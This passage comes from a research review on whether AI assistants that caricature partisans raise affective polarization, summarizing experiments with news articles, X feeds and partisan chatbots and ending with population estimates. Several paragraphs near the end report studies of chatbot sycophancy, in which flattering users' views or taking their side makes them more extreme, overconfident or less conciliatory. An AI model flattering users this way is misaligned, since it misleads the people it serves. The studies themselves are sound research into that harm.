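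Levendusky and Malhotra then wrote three articles and randomly assigned one to each of 1,587 people in a nationally representative sample. They told participants that the article had appeared in USA Today. One article depicted a deeply divided public whose members were hostile to the other side and unwilling to compromise. Another depicted a mostly moderate public, and the third was about a television program.

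People who read an article about a divided public rated the other party 3.6 points lower on the feeling thermometer than people who read about a moderate one. They were also more likely to give it a 0, listed more things they disliked about it, and were less comfortable having close friends in it. But their own policy views became more moderate. Levendusky and Malhotra think that readers disliked the people in the article and didn't want to resemble them.

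The 3.6-point difference probably overstates the harm, because it compares a harmful article with one that may have been helpful. If reading about moderate voters reduced dislike, as some corrections do, part of the difference comes from that reduction. Levendusky and Malhotra focused on this comparison partly because it gave them the most statistical power.

The article changed readers' feelings more clearly than their beliefs about policy. Their estimates of the distance between typical Democratic and Republican voters rose by only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a follow-up with 206 people, the other party's supporter made readers feel far more anger and sadness, and less hope, in the polarized article than in the moderate one. The difference was 1.4 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.4 for the supporter of the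 reader's own party. Readers also considered the hostile opponent much more typical of the other party than the compromising one.

So the dislike may have come more from reading about an unpleasant person and taking that person as typical than from a new estimate of what the other party wants. Levendusky and Malhotra can't separate the effects of incivility and disagreement, because the article participants read combined them.

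The result also suggests that information doesn't have to be surprising to change feelings. About 39 percent of participants said they saw stories like the one about a divided public often or all the time, compared with 9 percent for the moderate story. Reading one more familiar story apparently still affected their feelings, unless the moderate article produced most of the gap in feelings.

### Partisan news from the other side

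People can also form their picture of the other party from its own media. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, asked liberals to read articles from Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read articles from Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Every other day for 12 days, participants in the treatment group chose a political article from one of the assigned sites, submitted its address and wrote a short reaction. About two-thirds completed each of the six tasks properly, and browsing records showed that they spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each article. The final survey had 784 participants, 505 of them in the treatment group.

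Casas and colleagues found no increase in participants' hostility toward the out-party's supporters, even among strong partisans. They measured hostility with a feeling thermometer, questions about whether the other side is stupid or mean, and a question about how well participants understood the other side's views.

Treated participants' feelings changed slightly toward people who disagreed with them on some issues. For example, they felt colder toward people with different views on immigration and were more likely to think that people with opposing views on the economy were stupid. These changes would be important if they were real, because many questions to an assistant are about one issue. But Casas and colleagues made 21 comparisons, using three measures for each of seven groups of people, and about one of those would look significant by chance alone. None of the changes remained significant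 after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

The experiment found no effect on feelings toward the out-party, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one. If individual changes on the thermometer had a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 3 points and could easily miss a smaller one.

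The articles may also have been milder than the outlets' reputations suggest. Participants chose what to read, and they rated the outlets' positions as fairly moderate. For five of the six outlets, more than half of the written reactions were neutral or positive. One Democrat reported "a new grain of respect for Trump" after reading a piece by Ben Stein. The experiment therefore tested exposure to the other side's journalism, which sometimes improved that side's image, more than exposure to caricature.

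Other studies of news and messages from the other side have had mixed results. Casas and colleagues describe an experiment by Bail and others in which Twitter users followed an account that posted 24 messages a day from the other side's political elites. After a month, conservatives held more extreme policy views, but liberals didn't. In an experiment by Levy, people who subscribed on Facebook to the other side's news outlets became slightly less affectively polarized, by about 1 point, according to Stray and colleagues.

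### Hostile posts in social media feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest evidence that media content can raise dislike, from an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. For the first three days it changed nothing. For the next seven it removed hostile posts from view, added more of them or, in the control groups, left the feed alone.

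A language model scored political posts on eight features taken from the 25-treatment megastudy, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension reduced exposure by moving hostile posts far down the feed, and increased it by inserting hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning.

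| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts (%) | −91 | +23 |
| Warmth toward the out-party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the out-party, measured in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants probably didn't guess what the researchers wanted, because 74 percent noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The added posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but the survey afterward found no significant change in these emotions. That survey came only a day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the colder feelings lasted.

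This experiment is a rare test of whether making the other party look worse shifts feelings about as much as making it look better, in the opposite direction. The two shifts were nearly equal, although exposure changed much more in one condition than in the other. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so reducing exposure removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, while increasing it added only about 4. If those averages are a fair guide, each added post shifted feelings several times as much as each removed one. But both thermometer estimates have margins of error of about 2 points, and the added posts were among the most hostile available. The first few hostile posts of the day may also have most of the effect.

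Researchers haven't found the same effects when they rearranged feeds without targeting hostile content. Stray and colleagues summarize experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election that put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None changed affective polarization. In a 2026 study, Gauthier and others switched X users between the chronological and algorithmic feeds and also found no change in affective polarization.

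Stray and colleagues' own six-month experiment lowered the gap between in-party and out-party ratings by 1.5 points on average, and differences among its five algorithms may help explain why. One algorithm moved up posts with constructive qualities, such as compassion and reasoning. It had no statistically significant effect alone, but a version that also moved down insults and moral outrage had a significant one. Another algorithm replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as a well-known liberal expressing skepticism about immigration. It narrowed the gap by the experiment's estimate, but the effect was not statistically significant.

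This could mean that hostility matters more than stereotypes. However, the algorithm that challenged stereotypes started a month later than the ones that promoted constructive posts, and all the effects were so small that their ranking could be due to chance. Adding posts from reliable news outlets across the political spectrum worked about as well as removing hostility, even though that algorithm removed nothing, so accurate information may help too, at least when people see it regularly. But people whose feeds contained the added news or the stereotype-challenging posts reported worse experiences on the platforms.

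### How an assistant's answer differs

An assistant's answers are usually polite, and few would meet Piccardi and colleagues' definition of a hostile post, but they can still describe hostile people. The article in Levendusky and Malhotra's experiment described hostile voters but was itself meant to resemble ordinary national news. An assistant that calmly explains that Republicans see Democrats as a danger to the country gives a Democratic user much the same information as that article, and a check only for rude language would miss it.

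The experiments also gave participants particular people to be angry at. Readers of the newspaper article thought it described real voters, and the posts on X came from real accounts. An assistant more often describes a group in general terms, which is less vivid but harder to dismiss as one unpleasant person's opinion. The added posts on X also probably included many attacks on the out-party by people on the participant's own side. Such posts show participants how their own side feels. If You and Lee are right about in-party norms, that could increase dislike of the out-party regardless of what the posts claim about it. An assistant has no party, so its answers show how the user's own side feels only when they describe what that side thinks.

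An opponent's disagreement doesn't seem to be enough to increase dislike. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), exposure to an out-party supporter who disagreed with the participant lowered affective polarization by about 3 points in both parties. Exposure to one who agreed lowered it by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans.

Trust could make an assistant more influential than a stranger on X. Someone who relies on it for recipes and tax questions may also accept its account of Republicans, especially if it doesn't seem to take sides. But trust mainly affects whether people believe a claim, and the experiment with false statistics about the out-party showed that people can believe an unflattering claim without disliking the party more. Readers also don't always distrust partisan sources. For each of the six outlets in Casas and colleagues'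 study, fewer than half of the readers thought the articles contained false information.

Finally, people choose to ask an assistant about politics, whereas in these experiments researchers assigned the newspaper articles and changed the feeds on X. Someone who asks a question probably pays more attention to the answer than someone scrolling past a post. The user also influences the answer, since asking why Republicans hate immigrants invites a harsher description than asking what Republicans think about immigration. On the other hand, people can see hostile posts many times a day without looking for them, while an assistant's caricature of the other party reaches only those who ask about that party.

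The table compares the experiments that measured feelings toward the other side after exposure to unfavorable or exaggerated content. The effects aren't strictly comparable because the experiments used different amounts of exposure and different control groups.

| Experiment | Exposure | Hostility in the content | Effect on feelings toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levendusky and Malhotra | One article about a divided public | Yes | 3.6 points colder than after the moderate article |
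| Piccardi and colleagues | Seven days of added posts | Yes | 2.5 points colder |
| Casas and colleagues | Six articles from the other side's media | Varied | No detectable change |
| Tartaglione and de-Wit | One magnified chart | No | No detectable change |
| Dias and colleagues | False statistics in a survey | No | No detectable change |

Contempt between partisans is the most likely cause of the increases in dislike, particularly when it comes from someone readers see as typical. Calm exaggeration has had no clear effect, but researchers have tested it only in brief exposures, and no experiment has varied it separately from hostility. The magnified chart exaggerated no more than people already did, so the false statistics are the better test of what happens when beliefs become worse.

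A direct test would independently vary whether an assistant's answers were accurate or exaggerated and whether they were civil or contemptuous. If adjusting for thermometer ratings taken beforehand reduced the unexplained standard deviation to 12 points, a test with about 4,500 participants would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point effect of exaggeration. Detecting a 1-point difference in that effect between civil and contemptuous answers would take about 18,000 participants.

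## Experiments in which people talk to chatbots about the other party

Apparently nobody has tested whether chatbots that exaggerate partisans' views worsen affective polarization. But several teams have had Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot about politics and then measured how they felt about the other side. In one series of experiments, the chatbots exaggerated partisans' views, yet participants' beliefs became more accurate.

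### Bots that exaggerate can still correct people

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, by Benjamin Lira Luttges and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. The second experiment is the most useful here because it measured beliefs about the other party as well as feelings toward it. The participants were 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. On a scale from 1 to 5, they answered six questions about their environmental values, such as whether they would accept inconvenience to be more environmentally friendly. They also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer, and rated that party's supporters on a feeling thermometer.

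Each participant then spent ten minutes asking a chatbot what the other side thinks about environmental policy, before guessing and rating again. The chatbot was GPT-4o, prompted to answer as an American consumer who identifies as a Republican or a Democrat. The short prompt didn't specify which positions to take. The researchers also asked the bots the six questions.

| Average on the 1–5 scale | Republicans' views | Democrats' views |
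|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's guess before the conversation | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| The bot's answers | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican bot was 0.61 standard deviations too low and the Democratic bot 0.56 too high. The gap between the bots was 1.49 points, while the real gap between the parties was 0.42, so the party gap ratio was about 3.5. The ratio is so high partly because the real gap is small.

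After the conversation, participants' guesses were on average 0.39 points closer to the truth, and their warmth toward the other party had risen by 4.3 points. For Democrats, this happened because the bot's picture of Republicans, though too extreme, was much less wrong than their own. They had thought that the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately favored them.

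A simple rule describes what happens to the belief:

new belief = old belief + w × (bot's portrayal − old belief)

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who ignores the bot, to 1, for someone who adopts its portrayal completely. The Democrats' average guess was 1.49 standard deviations below the truth, and the bot's portrayal was 0.61 below it. If w is 0.5, the Democrats move halfway toward the bot and their average error falls to 1.05. But a Democrat who already knew the truth would also move halfway toward the bot and end up with an error of about 0.3. When the user and the bot are wrong in the same direction, the bot improves the beliefs of people who are more wrong than it is and worsens the beliefs of people who are less wrong.

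The real w seems to have been fairly high. Before the conversation, the average Democrat's guess was 1.68 points from the truth on the five-point scale, and afterward it was 0.63 points closer. The bot was off by 0.64 points, so adopting its position completely would have brought the guess about 1.04 points closer. Dividing 0.63 by 1.04 gives a w of about 0.6, assuming that nearly all the Democrats had guessed too low.

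People probably give less weight to an assistant in daily life than these participants did, because the participants were told to learn what the other side thinks and answered the same questions again minutes later. The experiment had no control group for beliefs, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing a second time. Ahler and Sood's results suggest that guessing can itself make people reconsider.

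If someone keeps returning to the same bot and w stays at 0.5, their belief moves closer to the bot's portrayal each time. The typical Democrat's error would fall from 1.49 to 1.05, then 0.83, then 0.72, and would settle at 0.61. The accurate Democrat's error would rise toward that same level. An exaggerating assistant can therefore make a badly misinformed public more accurate at first but later keep it from improving further.

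This result seems to conflict with the audit by Jeoung and colleagues, in which every model exaggerated more than people did, but the results differ mostly because the people in the studies were wrong by different amounts. In the audit, people's party gap ratio was about 1.35 and GPT-3.5's was about 3.3, so a w of 0.5 would raise a typical user's ratio to about 2.3. Lira Luttges and colleagues' bots exaggerated about as much as GPT-3.5 had, but the Democrats' guess for Republicans was 1.99 points below Democrats' actual average, or 4.7 times the real difference.

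Democrats may be unusually wrong about Republicans and the environment, so we can't assume that an exaggerating assistant would also correct them on guns or taxes. The Republican average used as the truth comes from 252 Republicans who take surveys for pay, and they described their personal values, not their policy views. If these Republicans care more about the environment than others do, the Democrats were less wrong than they seemed. Still, with a w of 0.6, the conversation would have made the Democrats' average guess more accurate unless the true Republican average was below about 2.4.

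### Why Republicans became more accurate too

The Republicans' improvement is harder to explain. Their guesses about Democrats became more accurate by about 0.16 points on the five-point scale, although their average guess had been only 0.24 standard deviations off and the Democratic bot was 0.56 off. If both had erred in the same direction, the bot would have made their guesses less accurate.

One reason is that Republicans had underestimated how much Democrats differ from them on this topic, while the bot exaggerated the difference. Republicans' average guess was 3.96, the true figure was 4.15 and the bot's was 4.58, so a shift toward the bot's figure would at first bring the guess closer to the truth. With a w of 0.5, the average guess would rise to 4.27, which is 0.12 too high instead of 0.19 too low. The average would have become less accurate only if w had been above about 0.6.

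The other reason is that the average guess can be fairly accurate even when many individual guesses are not. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured each person's accuracy as the distance between their guess and the truth. Republicans were off by 0.70 points on average, because some guessed far too low and others far too high. The bot was off by 0.43 points, so many Republicans could learn from it.

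If w is again 0.5, a Republican who guessed 3.0 would move to 3.79, much closer to 4.15. The bot would push only those who started between about 4.0 and 4.6 farther from 4.15. If the guesses followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the Republicans started in that range.

Researchers who audit a model by comparing its exaggeration with the public's average exaggeration will miss many people who could still learn from the model, because individual errors cancel out in the average. They will also miss that the people who get hurt are those who knew the most about the other party to begin with.

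### Warmer feelings, mostly gone in a week

More accurate beliefs explain only part of the increase in warmth. In the second experiment, each additional point of accuracy after the conversation was associated with about 2.5 more points of warmth. Since accuracy improved by 0.39 points on average, it would account for about 1 point of the 4.3-point increase in warmth. Among Republicans, warmth rose by 3.5 points, but this was unrelated to improvements in accuracy.

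Random error in the measure of beliefs may make the connection look weaker than it is, while enjoyment of the conversation may make it look stronger by increasing both learning and warmth. If we ignore both problems and assume the connection also holds in reverse, an assistant that made beliefs 0.39 points worse would reduce warmth by about 1 point. That is within the range of 0 to 2 points that the correction experiments suggested for a single factual claim.

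In the third experiment, 679 Democrats were assigned to talk to a Republican bot or to one of two control groups, which argued with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better or played Space Invaders. Afterward, those who had talked to the Republican bot rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2, compared with 17.0 after the argument about pets and 17.1 after the game. So chatting with an AI didn't raise warmth by itself.

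The 12-point difference may be somewhat too large. The researchers recruited 753 Democrats and excluded those who failed quality checks, such as people who kept switching to other browser tabs. If the three groups were the same size at the start, the Republican-bot group lost about 53 people and the other two lost about 21 between them. But even if all 53 had rated Republicans at 0, the group's average would have been 23, still 6 points above the other groups' averages.

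The bots' messages also differed from their answers to the questionnaire. The Republican bot's ratings caricatured Republicans, but its messages mostly didn't. Lira Luttges and colleagues classified every message and found that 46 percent of those from out-party bots contradicted a stereotype about the party. In the second experiment, only 1.5 percent confirmed one. When a Democrat described traditional values as closed-minded, the Republican bot replied that not everyone in the party was dismissive of others and that many were looking for common ground.

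That limits what we can conclude about exaggeration from the experiments. They show that a bot that fails an audit can still have a good effect, which is a reason not to treat audit scores as measures of harm. But we can't learn from them what happens when an assistant spends ten minutes confirming a user's stereotypes.

For the last two experiments, the researchers used a newer model, GPT-5.2-mini, and gave it a much more diplomatic prompt. They instructed the bot to acknowledge what was reasonable about the other side, admit where its own side was wrong, and emphasize shared values when they came up. In the fourth experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes, either to an out-party bot about immigration or to the pet bot. They then had to choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes.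 Sixty-seven percent of those who had talked to the out-party bot chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked to the pet bot.

The first experiment used a similar choice to compare human and AI partners. On average, participants were willing to spend 9.7 minutes contemplating their death to avoid three minutes with a human from the other party, and 5.1 minutes to avoid a bot. But the medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so the difference in averages comes mostly from a minority who strongly wanted to avoid the human. These people may be especially likely to form their impressions of the other party from software.

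The fifth experiment tested how long the effect lasts. Among 1,104 Democrats, talking with the Republican bot for five minutes raised warmth by 9.8 points compared with talking with the pet bot. A week later, among the 924 who answered again, the difference was 1.0 point and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Many participants rated Republicans at or near 0, which makes averages a poor summary. The researchers therefore also replaced each rating with its rank among all the ratings. On that measure, about 21 percent of the effect remained and was distinguishable from zero. Either figure is consistent with how quickly the effects of other brief treatments fade. The remaining effect seemed larger among the most extreme partisans, but the researchers' preplanned test didn't confirm this.

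### Chatbots that agree or disagree

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, by Do Won Kim and colleagues, tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as people expect the other party to behave. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote their position on it. GPT-4.1 then replied as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Each conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

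Besides affective polarization, Kim and colleagues measured how far apart participants thought the two parties' supporters were on the issue. The table compares three groups with the fourth, whose chatbot belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them. All the scales run to 100, and an asterisk marks results not distinguishable from zero.

| Chatbot's party and stance | Affective polarization | Warmth toward the out-party | Perceived distance between the parties | Affective polarization a month later |
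|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | +0.9* | −4.6 | −0.6* |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | +4.3 | −9.6 | −1.2* |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | +2.3 | −0.9* | −1.7* |

An out-party chatbot that agreed with people made them like the other party more, while an own-party chatbot that disagreed with them mainly made them like their own party less, by 2.3 points. The second effect also counts as a reduction in affective polarization, though it does little to reduce partisan animosity. Neither chatbot changed people's support for political violence or undemocratic practices, which was already low.

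At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered again, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their fellow partisans as 3.9 points further from their own position. This belief concerns how much views vary within a party, which models tend to get wrong.

The out-party chatbot that disagreed is the closest to a caricature, because it confirmed what most people expect. It seems to have lowered affective polarization, but there are good reasons to doubt that the expected disagreement had this effect. If it did, assistants that portray the other party as opposed to everything the user believes would be harmless or even helpful.

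Kim and colleagues told the disagreeing chatbots that people overestimate how extreme the other party is and gave examples, such as Democrats who favor stricter immigration policies. They instructed the chatbots to "change this misperception" and to be respectful throughout. Participants in this group therefore talked with a polite opponent instructed partly to correct stereotypes, which is almost the opposite of exaggerating the other party's views.

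Only 63 percent of the group reported afterward that the chatbot had mostly disagreed with them. Among those participants, warmth toward the other party was 0.7 points higher than in the comparison group and affective polarization was 1.8 points lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. People who notice disagreement may differ from people who don't, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit came from conversations that didn't feel like disagreement.

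The comparison group is also a problem. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot that took their side, and no group went without a conversation. If hearing agreement from one's own party raises affective polarization, the other three groups would look less polarized by comparison even if their chatbots had no effect.

Evidence from conversations between people also suggests that disagreement has little effect. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans they didn't know and had them talk by video for about 12 minutes. In the first study, 478 people described their perfect day to their partners. Those who knew that their partner supported the other party ended up 9 points warmer toward its voters than those who didn't know, but the difference had vanished three months later.

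In a second study with 338 people, some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other one. These conversations had no detectable effect on warmth, even though some participants heard a live opponent list their party's faults. The groups averaged fewer than 100 people, so Santoro and Broockman could easily have missed a small effect, and all the participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger.

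Lira Luttges and colleagues think their bots did better than human opponents because people don't fear being judged by a bot. That is possible, but the conversations also differed in content. Santoro and Broockman asked people to talk about what divides the parties, whereas nearly half of the messages from Luttges and colleagues' bots contradicted a stereotype.

Kim and colleagues' participants also rated how accurately each chatbot represented its party, giving above-average marks to the chatbots that behaved as expected and below-average marks to the ones that didn't. They trusted AI less after talking to an out-party chatbot that agreed with them than after talking to one that disagreed. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report caricatures, because a user who already has an exaggerated picture of Republicans may find an exaggerated answer convincing and complain about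 an accurate one.

### When users think the assistant is biased

How much weight people give an assistant depends on which party they think it favors. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's sources. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

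Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning removed 28 percent of the effect. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. A warning about bias that mentioned no party reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness less than either partisan warning did.

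Participants stayed engaged after the stronger warning, writing more and arguing more. The warning had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans, and on people with high and low affective polarization.

If suspicion has the same effect on beliefs about the other party, it would lower w by 28 percent, from about 0.6 to 0.43 in the example of the Democrats. Their guesses would then improve by about 0.45 points instead of 0.63. Distrust would reduce both the harm from an assistant's exaggerations and the benefit from its corrections.

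Suspicion may not weaken the effects of reassuring and unflattering answers equally, though. A Republican who thinks that ChatGPT favors Democrats has a reason to dismiss a reassuring answer about Democrats as propaganda, but less reason to dismiss an unflattering one, since a pro-Democratic source would be unlikely to invent it. In that case, suspicion would mostly lead people to reject corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison studied economic beliefs, so their results can't show whether this happens with beliefs about the other party.

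The effect was still 72 percent as large when participants had read the stronger warning moments earlier. Distrust of AI companies is therefore unlikely to protect people from an assistant's exaggerations.

### Chatbots that flatter the user's side

An assistant can also take the user's side without describing the other party. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) looked for it in political conversations by having a language model pose as users with five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. These simulated users argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, vaccines and elections. The researchers found a pattern of chatbots adopting the user's partisan framing, then checked for it in records of real conversations.

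The experiments on sycophancy mostly measure people's own opinions and choices. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, described in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. They found that flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers also warn that people's preference for such chatbots could create AI "echo chambers".

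More extreme opinions don't necessarily come with more dislike of the other party, and in Levendusky and Malhotra's experiment the two moved in opposite directions. But overconfidence could increase dislike, since someone certain of being right has less reason to think opponents mean well.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring about ordinary chatbots. Its abstract, which Human Progress reprints, describes a study with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decisions from economics and the social sciences. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, in that it was 28.7 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration when it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed hadn't expected. This may be because even a biased list includes considerations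 that the person hadn't thought of.

A more sycophantic version, with a difference of 58.7 points, had no significant effect on choices. In this experiment, heavy flattery removed a benefit but didn't make people more extreme than they were at the start. Rathje and colleagues found that it did make people more extreme, so the effect may depend on the topic or on what the researchers compare it with.

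Sycophancy can also change how people treat someone they are in conflict with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Such flattery is common, with 11 leading models endorsing users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* gives one proposed explanation, that flattering answers mention the other person's perspective less often.

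Similarly, a Democrat who complains about Republicans to a flattering assistant may come away feeling vindicated without reading anything false about what Republicans believe. An audit of factual accuracy would find nothing wrong. But a quarrel with a friend involves a particular person and a chance to apologize, so the effect may not carry over to a party with tens of millions of supporters.

Kim and colleagues' comparison group, whose chatbot belonged to the participant's party and agreed with them, comes closest to a test with affective polarization as the outcome. Of the four groups, it ended up the most polarized, by 3 to 5 points, and the most satisfied with the conversation. Every group talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot raised polarization or the other three lowered it. The higher satisfaction suggests that a company that trains its assistant on user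 ratings could end up favoring this kind of conversation.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned people to either an accurate or an exaggerating assistant, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Lira Luttges and colleagues compared chats with exaggerating bots to a chat about pets, Kim and colleagues varied party and agreement, and the sycophancy experiments varied how much the chatbot supported the user. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect that bots matched to real survey data would do better than theirs, but they didn't test any.

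A rough prediction from their data is that an accurate bot would leave Democrats about 1 point warmer toward Republicans than the exaggerating bot they used. The average Democrat began with an error of 1.68 points. With a w of 0.6, an accurate bot would reduce the error to 0.67, while the exaggerating bot reduced it to about 1.05. The prediction multiplies the difference between those two errors by 2.5, the points of warmth associated with each point of accuracy. It assumes that the correlation between beliefs and warmth is causal and that both bots are equally pleasant.

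The prediction also depends on what people believed before the conversation. An experiment that measured beliefs only afterward could find no average effect even if an exaggerating assistant had misled everyone who started out well informed, because it would average them together with people who started out badly misinformed.

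## From single conversations to a whole population

Answers that make users slightly colder toward the other party matter nationally only if many people get them, and often enough that new effects replace earlier ones as those fade. AI companies haven't published figures showing how often this happens, so any national estimate has to combine surveys, samples of conversations and guesses.

### How many people ask assistants about politics

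OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026. For the United States, the best figures on general use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so some Americans who never use a chatbot still get answers written by AI.

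Far fewer use chatbots for politics. In an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, about two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with more than seven in ten each for traditional media and social media (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans get and trust political information*). Only a third of these chatbot users said they had used one to find information about politics. The rest presumably came across it while doing something else, such as checking current events.

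In one poll by the survey company Verasight, about 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to learn about politics (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). In another, 61 percent said they never get news from chatbots (*AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source*, 2026).

| What US adults do | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Read AI search summaries | 60 |
| Use chatbots for any purpose | About 50 |
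| Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44 |
| Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | About 20 |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 19 |
| Used a chatbot to look for political information in the past week | About 7 |

It's unclear whether political use is growing. The Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in 2025, less than half of Verasight's figure for June 2026. But the two organizations recruit participants differently, so the gap may not reflect growth, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news is not rising in the United States or Britain. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a May 2026 survey of registered voters, 15 percent planned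 to seek political information from chatbots.

British figures are similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight voters used chatbots to get answers around the 2024 general election.

### How often an answer describes a party's supporters

Apparently nobody has counted how often assistants describe a party's supporters, let alone how often they exaggerate. The closest evidence comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zu (2026) used language models to classify what users wrote in 4.30 million public conversations between 2023 and 2025, but not what the assistants replied.

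Politics came up in 3.9 percent of the conversations. The figure was 18.7 percent among conversations that people had chosen to share through public links, but only 3.3 percent in WildChat, the largest of the three datasets, whose users had agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations released. Among WildChat conversations from North America, it was 2.3 percent. None of these datasets is a representative sample of users.

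Even these small shares overstate how often people ask about voters, because Zu's definition of politics includes requests for help with benefits, courts and official forms. Elections and voting made up only 4.8 percent of WildChat's political conversations, compared with 18.7 percent for government services. Across all three datasets, 65 percent of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 9 percent expressed an opinion or argued. The classifier also labeled too many messages political. Human coders who checked 3,000 messages disagreed with about a quarter of its "political" labels.

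We can use these shares to estimate roughly how often a user sees a description of a party's supporters. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports 700 million weekly users in 2025, and Zu cites OpenAI's count of 18 billion messages a week at the time, or about 26 per user. If 2.3 percent of those messages were political, the average user sent one political message every 12 days. If we assume that one in ten political messages led to such a description, the average user would see one about every four months.

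The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the other inputs are rough. Americans may send more messages than users elsewhere, and use has probably grown since 2025. The calculation also leaves out search summaries, which reach more people than chatbots do. Nobody has published how often these summaries describe Democrats or Republicans.

### An estimate for the whole population

A simple formula combines reach, frequency and fading:

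average shift = share of people reached × effect per exposure × exposures per week ÷ (1 − weekly retention)

The last part accounts for effects that remain from earlier weeks. Suppose a week's answers make a user 1 point colder toward the other party, and half of any effect is left a week later. The user is 1 point colder after the first week, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and the total levels off at 2. That final level equals the weekly effect divided by one minus retention, the share of an effect left after a week.

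The table shows a low case, a high case and how much the move from one to the other multiplies the result.

| Input | Low case | High case | Multiplies the shift by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Effect per exposure (points) | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Exposures per week | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Weekly retention | 21% | 50% | 1.6 |
| **Average shift (points)** | **0.06** | **4.8** | **76** |

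Both cases are illustrations, since nobody has measured the inputs for exaggerating assistants. The correction experiments suggest a range of effects for a single factual claim, starting at zero, and the effects per exposure used here come from the upper part of that range. The lower retention figure is the rank-based one from *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. The higher one is close to what the 25-treatment megastudy implies. In that study, 32 percent of the effect was left after two weeks, so about 57 percent would be left after one week if the effect fades at a constant rate.

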